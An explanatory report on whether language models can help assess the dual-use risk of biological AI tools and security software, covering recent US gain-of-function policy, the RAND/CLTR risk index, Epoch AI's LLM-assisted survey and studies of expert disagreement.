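# Using Large Language Models to Assess the Dual-Use Risk of Software and Biological Tools

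## What is a dual-use risk assessment, and which steps might a language model take over?

A dual-use risk assessment is a structured judgement of whether something with a legitimate purpose could also help someone cause serious harm, and how easily. It may cover a research proposal, a published paper, a piece of security software or a biological tool. Biological tools are specialised software, often AI models, that predict or design biological molecules, sequences or systems. Assessors work mostly from technical documents, such as papers, abstracts, manuals, code repositories and model cards (the short descriptions that developers publish alongside AI models). They score each item against a rubric, a written set of criteria with a scale for each. Experts can no longer review all the tools and papers, so several groups are testing whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots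 such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do part of the work.

Protein design software is an example of dual use in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The user of a design program specifies a structure or a function, and the program proposes sequences that should produce it. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues, 2026) describes uses in drugs, vaccines, industrial biotechnology and the detection of dangerous biological agents. It also warns that a designed protein may act like a known toxin while sharing little of its sequence. Screening for similarity to known toxins would then miss it.

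A software example of dual use is the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of malformed inputs until it crashes. A crash often marks a security flaw. The software's maker can use the fuzzer to find and patch the flaw, but a criminal who finds it first may be able to use it to break in.

In both examples the harm comes from a tool that works exactly as intended, so proof that a tool works well does not show that it is safe to release. Assessors have to ask who might misuse it, what else that person would need, how bad the result could be, and what the tool adds to existing means such as internet search engines. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) insist on this last comparison in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

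### The five steps

An assessment has five steps: finding the items, extracting facts from their documents, scoring each criterion, combining the scores, and deciding what to do. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer carried out all five on a small scale in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025). They asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to each assess up to four real projects from iGEM, an annual student competition in genetic engineering. In one project, a team had tried to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches by helping it evade the insects' immune defences. The worry was that someone could use the same methods to enhance other pathogens.

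Finding the items to assess was nearly trivial for four projects. The researchers used a pilot survey of a separate group of experts to pick projects that raised enough concern to merit review. For a whole field, this step means searching databases and code repositories, removing duplicates and deciding what falls within scope. The searching is clerical, but deciding the scope takes technical knowledge and some view of which harms matter. Mistakes at this step are unusually hard to notice because an item that the search misses never receives a score for anyone to question.

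The next step is to extract the facts about each tool. Greene and colleagues prepared a packet of four to eight pages on each project, condensed from a safety form that every iGEM team must fill in. Their method would not suit a large survey of software tools, because the assessor usually has to find the facts in documents written for other purposes. These facts include what the tool produces, what data the developers trained it on, whether anyone can download it, and whether anyone has tested its output in a laboratory. Copying an answer that the document states plainly is clerical work, but finding one in a methods section or a supplementary file requires an understanding of the science. The reader must also distinguish "the developers did not report this" from "the tool cannot do this", which are easy to confuse when reading quickly.

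Scoring is the main technical step. The iGEM reviewers answered questions, adapted from a US government guide, about the nature, size and likelihood of each project's possible harms and benefits. Some questions were open and some had a fixed scale. To answer them, a reviewer has to imagine how the document could lead to harm and judge how many obstacles stand in the way. This step also involves value judgments because of how the scale is worded. A reviewer can use expertise to estimate roughly how many people an accident might affect, but not to decide whether that number counts as "significant".

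Combining the scores can be simple arithmetic, although the iGEM reviewers used judgement, giving each project one overall rating for risk and one for benefit on five-point scales. For example, a rubric might score severity of harm and ease of misuse from 1 to 5. Tool A scores 5 for severity and 1 for ease, while Tool B scores 3 on both. Adding the scores gives 6 for each tool. Multiplying them gives 5 for A and 9 for B, so B looks worse. Taking each tool's higher score gives 5 for A and 3 for B, so A looks worse. A spreadsheet can do any of these calculations, but choosing among them is a value judgement about how much weight to give a remote catastrophe relative to a smaller, more likely harm.

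Deciding what to do about a risk also depends mostly on values. Greene and colleagues gave reviewers eight possible measures, including extra training, closer monitoring, a plan for communicating the results, changes to the experiment and stopping the project altogether. Reviewers rated each on a four-point scale from unnecessary to required for the project to continue. Two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much useful research to give up to reduce it, and the experts in this study disagreed about both.

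Finding and extraction are therefore the natural steps to try with a language model first, because a person can check much of the output against the source. Whether to use one for scoring is contested. Combining needs no language model once someone has chosen the rule, and the final decision needs a person or body that can be held accountable for it.

### DURC, PEPP and the current US rules

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from US policy on federally funded biology. Dual use research of concern, or DURC, is life-science research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or PEPP, is one that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to escape existing immunity, enough that it may seriously threaten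 public health or national security.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) brought oversight of DURC and of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs) into a single framework. Research fell into Category 1, the DURC category, if it met three conditions: it involved an agent or toxin from a defined set, drawn largely from existing government lists; experts reasonably anticipated at least one of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment; and the institution or the funder judged that the work met the definition of DURC. Category 2, for PEPPs, had the same structure but a narrower set of pathogens and outcomes. The policy defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.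 Checking the agent against a list is close to clerical work, predicting the outcome is technical, and judging whether the work meets the definition of DURC requires both technical knowledge and value judgements.

That policy is no longer in force. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order, replaces the 2024 policy entirely.

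The new categories have different names and are more sharply defined. Dangerous gain-of-function research seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes that make a biological agent more dangerous, and could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund it. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research could lead to such an outcome, and agencies may fund it only after an independent review body has confirmed that it does not meet the first definition. Another category, international research of concern, covers work in countries or with institutions that the government distrusts, and risky work in countries with weak oversight.

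The most important change for anyone hoping to automate part of an assessment is the move from what the U.S. Government calls a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Lists were known to miss work that deserved examination. Greene and colleagues point out that none of the four iGEM projects involved an agent or outcome that would have triggered mandatory review, yet experts thought all four worth examining. A computer can check a name against a list without a language model, but with the list gone, more of the work is judging what an experiment might lead to.

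The rules are not yet fully in effect. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice of 28 July, keeps projects already identified as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy allowed 120 days, until 17 November 2026, for guidance to research institutions, and 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for departments to issue their wider guidance. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December. The University of South Alabama's undated compliance page, *Dangerous Gain of Function (DGoF) Research*, describes the university's procedures as still awaiting that guidance.

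Software falls largely outside these policies. In 2024 the government only encouraged institutions to oversee computational models that could directly enable the design of a PEPP or a new agent. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed this way. For AI in biology more generally, the White House chose to have an interagency group monitor developments rather than impose a ban, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A protein design tool would therefore normally face this federal review only when someone proposes to make what it has designed.

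DURC and PEPP are still useful as descriptions. Pannu and colleagues matched each experimental outcome in the 2024 policy to a corresponding capability of a biological AI model. In May 2025, they judged that developers had fully realised and validated only one of their example capabilities, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity. They too argued against lists of pathogens and for rating a model by what it enables people to do.

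Under the 2026 policy, people remain responsible at every stage. The lead researcher must assess the proposal and attest to the result in writing. An institutional panel of at least five qualified members weighs risks and benefits, the independent body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Each year, the independent body may also audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations, which state that a project raises no such concern. An audit of that size is well suited to triage, a first sorting to decide which items experts examine and in what order. A language model might help with the sorting, but it cannot sign an attestation, for which a researcher or an institution answers under penalty of law.

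### What the model does with a document and a rubric

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. To use one as an assessor, a person gives it the document, the rubric, and an instruction to score each criterion from 1 to 5 and copy out the passage that supports each score. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models write out their reasoning at length before they give the score.

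The model therefore outputs a score of 4 because 4 was a likely continuation of the preceding text, and a second run on the same document may return a 3. The model generates the supporting passage in the same way. The passage is usually a faithful copy, but it can be garbled or invented, so someone should search for it in the original document. That search is quick, but confirming that the passage justifies a 4 takes as much expertise as scoring the criterion.

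In a dual-use assessment of a protein design tool, the language model is used to assess the tool. This is easy to confuse with the more familiar research on whether language models themselves help people cause harm, in which the model is the thing assessed. Pannu and colleagues describe the methods used in that research: giving the model multiple-choice questions, trying to draw harmful behaviour out of it (red-teaming), and running trials in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it (uplift studies).

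Tests of whether a model could help someone cause harm do not show how well it can assess a tool's risk, and vice versa. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still give a dangerous tool a low risk score. Deep knowledge of virology may make a model both worrying in the hands of a malicious user and promising as an assessor.

### How to tell whether the ratings are any good

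Researchers check whether a model's rating is right by comparing it with a reference standard, usually the judgement of an expert panel. This standard is the best answer available, but it may be wrong, particularly where experts disagree. If the panel overlooks a hazard that the model catches, the model's correct rating is counted as an error.

In a hypothetical example, a panel examines 1,000 tools and finds 50 of them concerning. A model then rates the same tools, and the researchers flag any tool that scores 4 or 5.

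| | Concerning (panel) | Harmless (panel) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 tools, 50 of which are concerning. Sensitivity is the share of concerning tools that the model flags. If it flags 40 of the 50, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless tools that it leaves unflagged. If it leaves 855 of the 950 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Even at these rates, only 40 of the 135 flagged tools, about 30%, are concerning, because harmless tools are so much more common that a 10% error rate among them produces 95 false alarms. Experts who read only the flagged tools would have 865 fewer to review, but they would never see the ten concerning tools that the model missed.

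Counting a score of 3 as a flag as well might catch some of those ten, but it would also raise more false alarms. Choosing the cut-off is another value judgment, even though it looks like a technical setting, because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous tool than to waste an expert's time.

Consistency is the extent to which repeated runs, or different raters, give the same item the same score, whether or not that score is right. Accuracy requires some consistency, because if a model gives one document a 2 on one run and a 4 on another, at least one of those scores is wrong. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A model that gives all 1,000 tools a score of 1 has perfect consistency and perfect specificity, and it agrees with the panel on 950 tools (95%), compared with 895 for the model in the table. Yet its sensitivity is zero, and taking a majority vote over ten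 runs would not help, since every run would miss the same 50 tools.

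## How are AI-enabled biological tools rated for misuse?

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (September 2025) rates 57 biological tools by how much they could help someone who wanted to cause harm. RAND Europe, the European arm of the research organisation RAND, produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks. They scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores into one. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the web page of a follow-up project, 13 tools were rated Red (high concern), 15 were rated Amber (each needs its own follow-up assessment), and the other 29 called for no immediate action.

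The Index helps choose which tools to study more closely, before any hands-on testing. In an earlier CLTR post, *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues argued for starting with the scientific literature and expert opinion rather than by testing every tool. Biological tools differ so much that a test built for a protein design program is useless for one that assembles genomes. It is also hard to know which tools to test. A few large companies build the leading chatbots, but advanced biological tools come from many universities and firms, and some take little computing power to train. Tests can also be dangerous, because designing one may mean working out how to complete a step in making a weapon. Smith and colleagues would therefore consider testing only for high-risk types of tool, and only where the literature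 and experts cannot supply enough information for a decision.

### From 1,131 tools to 13

Zakaria, in the seminar presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), divides the work into six steps: defining categories, searching, shortlisting, surveying the landscape, assessing individual tools and calculating the composite. The eight categories are:

- viral vector design (vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy)
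- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

Most of these describe ordinary medical and industrial research. A tool is in the Index because of what it does, whether or not anyone suspects it is dangerous.

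The search found 1,131 different tools: 890 from the literature, 196 from experts the researchers consulted, and 45 from a targeted search. Zakaria mentions no language model for this step. The three counts add up to the total, so the literature search alone may have missed up to 241 tools, about a fifth, which matters for anyone planning to automate the search.

The researchers then picked out 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities, meaning they might be among the most advanced of their kind. From these they chose a "minimal set" of 57 that covered a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. This was a sensible way to use limited expert time, but the share of assessed tools rated Red, 23%, may not hold for biological tools in general. The other 1,074 tools have no composite score, and some may be comparable to a Red tool but were left out because the researchers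 had already chosen one like them.

In the landscape survey, the full set of tools came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The researchers also mapped tools onto a "risk chain", the stages someone would have to complete to develop a biological weapon.

The capability score measures what harm a tool could help someone do, and the maturity and availability score measures how well developed the tool is and who can obtain it. RAND's summary gives the resulting colours but not the points on each scale or the rule for combining them, so a reader cannot tell, for instance, what colour a highly capable tool would get if its developers had never released it.

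More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, according to Zakaria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 61.5% for what appears to be the same group, which would be eight of the 13. At least some of this pattern comes from the scoring method. Availability is part of the composite, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one.

The Index also does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend research competition, interpret this as a deliberate precaution, since a public list of the most worrying tools could help people who want to cause harm. They add that protein engineering had the most tools in need of action. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it prevents outside groups from running a language model on the same 57 tools and comparing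 its ratings with the published colours.

### Rating an invented tool

Suppose a university group publishes SudsFold, a fictional program for improving the enzymes in laundry detergent. The user pastes in a protein's sequence, and the program suggests small changes that should keep the protein intact in hot water. In their paper, the developers report that nine of twelve altered enzymes survived higher temperatures in the laboratory. Anyone can download the code and the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. The paper does not mention misuse.

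SudsFold belongs in the protein engineering category, but a keyword search might not find it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adapted initial keywords from RAND Europe and CLTR for its survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), and published the adapted list. On one academic database, the protein engineering query matches papers that contain a phrase such as "protein design", "protein folding" or "de novo design" together with a term such as "machine learning". A paper about stabilising detergent enzymes might use none of those phrases. An expert's suggestion or a different kind of search could still add SudsFold to the survey.

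SudsFold is next considered for the shortlist, which it can make only if it looks like one of the most advanced tools of its type. Otherwise, it is added to the 1,074 tools that the Index counts but does not rate. If it is shortlisted, an assessor has to answer questions like those below. The wording is illustrative, but each question is relevant to one of the Index's two scores.

| Question | Score it informs | Answer for SudsFold | Source of the answer |
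|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone download it? | Maturity and availability | Yes, both code and weights | Stated in the documents; following the link confirms it |
| Does it work in the laboratory? | Maturity and availability | Yes, for nine of twelve detergent enzymes | Stated in the documents |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Maturity and availability | Some programming and some biology | Inference from the manual; a trial with users would be firmer |
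| Does it work on other kinds of protein? | Misuse-relevant capability | Probably, if the training data were broad | Inference from the training data; a test would settle it |
| What does it add to existing software? | Misuse-relevant capability | Perhaps little | Inference by someone who knows the rival tools; a side-by-side test would be firmer |
| Does it work on harmful proteins? | Misuse-relevant capability | Unknown | Only a test could settle it, and the test might be hazardous |

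The documents are mostly enough to score maturity and availability, which would be high, but they help much less with capability. Reading the same paper, an assessor who thinks mainly about detergent might score capability low, while another who notices that the program accepts any protein sequence might score it medium.

Suppose the Index used a simple rule for widely available tools: Red if capability is high, Amber if it is medium, and no action if it is low. (This rule, like SudsFold, is invented.) The colour would then depend entirely on the capability score, for which the documents provide the least evidence, so a language model could copy every stated fact correctly and still get the colour wrong.

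Testing would reduce the uncertainty, but Smith and colleagues were worried by tests like running the program on harmful proteins. Trying it on harmless proteins unlike detergent enzymes would be safer. Success would show that the method works more widely, though not that it works on anything dangerous.

Even an accurate rating can go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how AI agents, language models that can plan a task and operate other software, can already choose and run some biological tools. If an agent could install SudsFold and interpret its output, the program would take less skill to use even though its developers had changed nothing. Someone would have to rate it again, but they could not learn this from SudsFold's own documents.

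### Other ways to divide the question

RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (February 2026) starts from a change someone might make to a virus using AI, whereas the Index starts from a piece of software. According to a summary by Think Tank Weekly, the RAND tool separately scores the severity of the change and the capability needed to make it.

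Scoring the actor separately shows more clearly than the Index's headings that a free program may be available to everyone but useful only to a specialist with a well-equipped laboratory. It also makes a rating easier to update. When a new tool makes a difficult modification easier, the consequences of that modification stay the same and only the capability required of the actor falls. The drawback for automated assessment is that a developer's paper may contain little about the consequences or the required capability, so the person or language model doing the scoring needs to know about viruses, laboratories and the people who might misuse them.

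Pannu and colleagues begin with a list of capabilities of concern, which a biological AI model should not have without being examined first. They would prioritize capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and have evaluators check for them before a model is released. This narrows the assessor's task to deciding whether a document describes a capability on the list, which is closer to matching than to estimating. That may be easier for a language model, although this is an inference from the form of the question, not a measured result.

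Assessors also need to check regularly how far each capability has progressed. Pannu and colleagues found only one of their examples fully realised. Eight months later, Zakaria cited researchers who had used generative AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made the viruses, which killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, but a rating that treated whole-genome design as hypothetical would have needed revision.

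The more recent *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts capabilities into tiers by what a system can do, who can use it and how serious the consequences could be. Data analysis and compound library screening are in the low tier. The paper describes the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system. It treats risk as dependent on context because the same capability can be used for both therapies and attacks.

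All these schemes are hard to validate because there is no record of attacks with biological AI tools to check scores against. Experts also disagree about the underlying danger. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which maps the capabilities of a family of protein models onto the stages of biological risk, cites some researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk and others who think it highly likely that AI will make attackers more capable. A Red rating therefore records the concern of people who applied a particular rubric, not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

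### What a language model has already extracted

Epoch AI's survey shows how much of the finding and extraction a language model can do. It covers 1,196 AI models in biology, nearly all released since September 2024, in categories adapted from the Index. Epoch added general-purpose biology models and research agents to these categories, and also included the leading general-purpose language models. The survey records facts such as what each model does, what data its developers used, how open it is and whether its developers took any precautions, but it does not rate risk.

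The search produced roughly 34,000 results. Language models narrowed these down and then filled in the database, with people stepping in at certain points.

| Stage | Work by language models | Work by people |
|---|---|---|
| Search | None; ordinary database queries | Added well-known models by hand |
| Screening of titles and abstracts | GPT-5-mini answered yes, no or maybe | No check reported |
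| Screening of full papers | A language model read the whole text | Downloaded 478 papers that software could not fetch |
| General facts (category, training data, openness) | Gemini 3.0 Flash extracted them | Checked all fields for 72 "notable" models |
| Safeguards | Gemini 3.0 Flash extracted them | Checked every entry that reported a safeguard |

For the other 1,124 models, most of the database therefore comes from a language model's reading of a paper, which nobody at Epoch checked against the original. Epoch did take some precautions against errors. A paper rated "maybe" at the abstract stage went on to the next stage, because missing a relevant paper would be worse than screening an extra one. The extraction model had to supply a word-for-word quotation for most facts and leave a field empty if the paper did not give the information.

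Under the instructions on safeguards, developers got no credit for writing that they had considered the risks or that the benefits outweighed them. They had to describe something they had done, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data. A risk assessment counted only if they described a formal process carried out before release, such as a documented analysis or a consultation with biosecurity experts. These tests are much clearer than deciding whether a possible harm is "significant", and they depend on what the developers wrote.

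By this standard, about 30 of the 1,196 models (2.5%) had a documented risk assessment. Leading general-purpose language models made up 60% of those, leaving about a dozen others. Safeguards of any kind appeared for 3.2% of all models, with a rate of 95% among the leading language models and 1.4% among the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier survey of 375 biological tools with a similar overall result of 3%.

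The manual check could remove safeguards that Gemini had reported by mistake. Outside the 72 notable models, however, it could not recover safeguards that Gemini had missed, because nobody went back to the papers marked as having none. Extraction also relied on the papers, so precautions that developers described only on a website or in a code repository could have been missed. The true share of models with safeguards is therefore more likely to be above 3.2% than below it, although Gemini would have to have missed a great many for safeguards to be common. It is less clear how much the check reduced errors in the 2.5% figure. The extraction instructions treated risk assessments as a type of safeguard, but Epoch reports them separately and does not specify whether staff checked those entries too.

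Epoch also did not measure whether the safeguards work. It warns that some are easy to undo. For example, if developers leave dangerous sequences out of the training data but release the weights, someone else can train the model further on those sequences.

Epoch publishes no error rate for either the screening or the extraction. A researcher verified or corrected every field for the 72 notable models, so counting the corrections would have shown how often the language model was wrong. That rate might not apply to the rest of the database, because the notable models include many famous systems, whose papers may be easier to interpret than those of a small academic group.

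Developers rarely publish risk assessments of their own tools, so assessors usually have to infer the risks from a paper written to show that the tool is useful. If the paper doesn't mention misuse, that isn't evidence that the tool is safe.

### The planned Risk Index Observatory

RAND intends to go further than Epoch by using a language model in the risk rating itself. The Index is a snapshot, and RAND says it is developing a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory. Plans for the Observatory include a public website with summaries and charts, and more detailed assessments that only trusted government users could see.

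Parts of the process would "eventually" be automated. Software would search the web for new biological tools in close to real time, and a domain-specific language model, one adapted to a particular field, would parse their technical descriptions. The model's output would support a preliminary risk screening and help decide which tools experts should review first. RAND does not identify the model or explain how it would be adapted. It also does not say whether experts would eventually review the tools ranked lowest in the screening.

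Epoch's survey is the closest working equivalent, but it tests only part of this plan. Epoch used language models to identify papers that describe biological AI models and to extract facts from those papers. The Observatory would also need its model to help judge which tools are dangerous, and the facts in the paper would not be enough to judge a tool like SudsFold.

RAND does not report the planned system's sensitivity, specificity or any other accuracy figures, and does not compare its ratings with the Index's. RAND is better placed than outsiders to make that comparison because it knows which 57 tools the Index covered, but 13 Red tools are too few to measure sensitivity precisely.

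RAND also plans a calculator that would rate a tool's risk and suggest voluntary safeguards after developers enter the tool's characteristics and their release plans. This could avoid some of the guesswork in rating a tool from its paper, since SudsFold's developers would know what they had trained it on and might already have tried it on other proteins. However, developers would also have a reason to want a low score, and RAND states that the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

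## How much do human experts agree about dual-use risk?

Since there is no record of attacks to check dual-use ratings against, anyone testing a language model has to compare its ratings with those of experts. This is a fair test only if the experts largely agree. The few studies that have measured this found that experts disagree a good deal, at least on borderline cases.

### The iGEM study

Greene and colleagues collected their data between July and November 2021. For each of the four student projects, 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Everyone worked alone.

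The experts' ratings for two of the projects spanned four of the five points on the scale. The experts also used the government's definition of DURC to estimate how much of today's synthetic biology research could qualify, and their answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

The researchers had expected experts' ratings to vary less than students', because experts share more knowledge. They found no sign of this, though with only 18 experts they could have missed a modest difference. Experts gave lower ratings on average, 2.32 against 2.93 for students. The gap was widest for a project to make psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, which experts rated 1.80 and students 3.50. Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as dual use. If so, one more sentence in the instructions might have removed much of the gap for that project.

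Experts gave the project with the cockroach-killing fungus the lowest average rating, 1.60. Yet iGEM considers that project a near miss and introduced new policies on such work the following year. If researchers used these ratings as a reference standard, they would mark a model wrong for flagging the project as a risk.

Students rated each project both before and after answering detailed questions about its harms and benefits, and their average ratings hardly changed. The questions may still have helped some people, since individual students' ratings may have moved in opposite directions and experts did not give a first rating. But it would be unwise to assume that working through a rubric improves the overall rating.

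Experts also disagreed about what to do. Across the eight possible safety measures, two experts chosen at random agreed about 60% of the time on whether to endorse a measure, which is only slightly more than chance. The average expert endorsed 2.43 of the eight, or 30%, and two people who each endorsed 30% of the measures at random would agree about 58% of the time, mostly because both would say no. (Similarly, in *The Ergogenic Effect of Caffeine in Rodents*, reviewers agreed about study quality 61% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Experts agreed 81% of the time about modifying or stopping a project, since few wanted to do either, and 53% of the time about the other six measures.

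### What a committee of five could miss

Institutions normally use committees to make these decisions, and the 2026 U.S. Government policy keeps the minimum committee size at five. Greene and colleagues therefore calculated how often a committee of five would have no member who wanted to stop a project.

| Project | Main worry | Experts who would stop it | Chance that a committee of five includes no such expert |
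|---|---|---|---|
| Using insects to spread protective viruses among crops | Someone could spread harmful viruses the same way | 2 of 8 | 23.7% |
| Making psilocybin in bacteria | Cheap production of an illegal drug | 1 of 8 | 51.3% |
| Building proteins from non-standard parts | New toxins, or DNA orders that evade screening | None | 100% |
| Helping a fungus evade cockroaches' immune defences | Someone could enhance other pathogens | None | 100% |

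Two of the eight experts wanted to stop the insect project, so the chance that none of five randomly chosen reviewers would want to stop it is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or 23.7%. For psilocybin, where one of the eight wanted to stop the work, the chance is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or 51.3%.

These figures depend on the opinions of three people at most, so they are less precise than they look. If 10% of all experts would stop a project, a committee would have no such member 59% of the time, compared with 8% of the time if 40% of experts would stop it.

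The same arithmetic shows how institutions could treat identical projects differently. If two universities each picked five reviewers at random for the insect project, there would be a 36% chance that exactly one of the two committees included someone who wanted to stop it. The chance would be 50% for the psilocybin project. A single objector might not sway the other members, but a committee without one might never discuss the objection. Greene and colleagues add that groups that start out in agreement tend to become more certain through discussion.

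The 2026 policy may reduce these differences by sending potentially dangerous projects to a single national review body. The White House science office and other agencies may also check whether funders apply the policy consistently. But researchers and their institutions still screen projects first. If they miss one, it reaches the national body only if the funding agency spots it or the body happens to pick it for an audit.

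The iGEM study probably overstates how much real committees differ. Committee members can pool what they know and question the researchers, but several reviewers in the study complained that they had too little information. The projects were also borderline by design, because the study team chose ones that had raised concern and iGEM's rules exclude work with the most dangerous pathogens. Experts would presumably agree more about a random sample of research, most of which Greene and colleagues believe has little or no dual-use potential.

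However, some of these limits matter less for testing a language model. A model that rates tools from their papers cannot question the developers either, and experts most need help with borderline tools.

### A newer study of virus papers

More recently, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology, whether each of 22 virus papers described dangerous gain-of-function research. The specialists used the seven experimental outcomes that also appear in the 2026 policy. All three said yes to nine papers and no to six, and they split on the other seven.

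Two of the three specialists, chosen at random, would therefore agree on about 79% of the papers, compared with roughly 51% by chance. This is much better than in the iGEM study, but the specialists had an easier task: a yes-or-no question about finished experiments. They also did not work independently. The most experienced one wrote an evaluation first, and the other two then said whether they agreed, which may have made agreement look higher than it was. (The published table also lists one paper twice, once as unanimous and once as a split, perhaps by mistake.)

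Some of the disagreements seem to be about how to read the rule, which more knowledge of virology would not settle. In one experiment, scientists moved genes from a highly virulent virus into a harmless relative. The most experienced specialist thought the result was unlikely to be worse than the virulent virus, but it could still be worse than the harmless one, so whether the rule applies depends on which virus is the right comparison. In another experiment, the scientists seem to have expected an altered virus to suppress immune defences, but it did not, and the specialists had to decide whether the expectation was enough for the rule to apply.

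### What disagreement means for testing a model

When experts differ this much, a single expert's score is a poor reference standard. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), for example, two experts rated analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents with and without added instructions. The instructions appeared to improve quality by 0.39 points, but the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average. If only one expert had rated the analyses, the result could have depended on which one the researchers chose.

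Disagreement among experts also limits how well any model can score. Suppose 72% of experts would give one answer for each safety measure and 28% would give the other. Two random experts would agree 60% of the time, as in the iGEM study. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match a random expert 72% of the time, and no model could do better except by luck or by learning that expert's habits.

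Researchers can avoid this ceiling by comparing the model with the panel's majority view, but then they need to compare each expert with the majority too. In this example, experts agree with one another only 60% of the time, but an ordinary expert matches the majority 72% of the time. A model that also matched the majority 72% of the time would be as good as an ordinary expert, but it would look better if researchers compared its score with the 60%.

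He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this mistake in research on software engineering. In one dataset, six people had rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for changes to code. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with one another was 0.69, while GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.75. GPT-4 appeared to have done better than the people, but a median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than a single person. When the researchers compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's.

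Testing a model only on items that people dispute can also make it look better than it is. GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than humans at rating disputed summaries of code, but when He and colleagues put one of the human raters in its place, that person seemed to have an even larger lead. This happens because choosing items on which certain raters disagree guarantees that those raters will look unreliable, so anyone whose ratings were not used to choose the items looks good by comparison. Nobody appears to have run these checks on dual-use ratings, but the same problem would arise with any panel.

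### Building a reference standard when experts disagree

The usual remedy for disagreement is a larger panel. If the disagreement is random error, averaging more ratings cancels much of it out. The standard formula for the reliability of the average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rater. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses, and the reliability of a single rater was only 0.27. The formula gives about 0.53 for three such raters, 0.65 for five and 0.79 for ten.

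In that study, though, the experts disagreed systematically. They had different principles about what an AI system should do for people in distress, so some consistently gave high scores where others gave low ones. Adding raters would give a more stable average, but that average could be a position hardly anyone holds.

Discussion works better when people disagree about how to apply written guidance. For *ROBoto2* (2025), two reviewers assessed 20 clinical trials for bias, and one was consistently stricter. They then met, reread the official guidance and resolved every difference. A dual-use panel could do the same, although members may defer to the most senior person. To reduce such deference, Greene and colleagues recommend that members first form a view in private and then each present it in full before any discussion. Test organisers should also keep the private scores, because a consensus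 score cannot show how much the experts disagreed.

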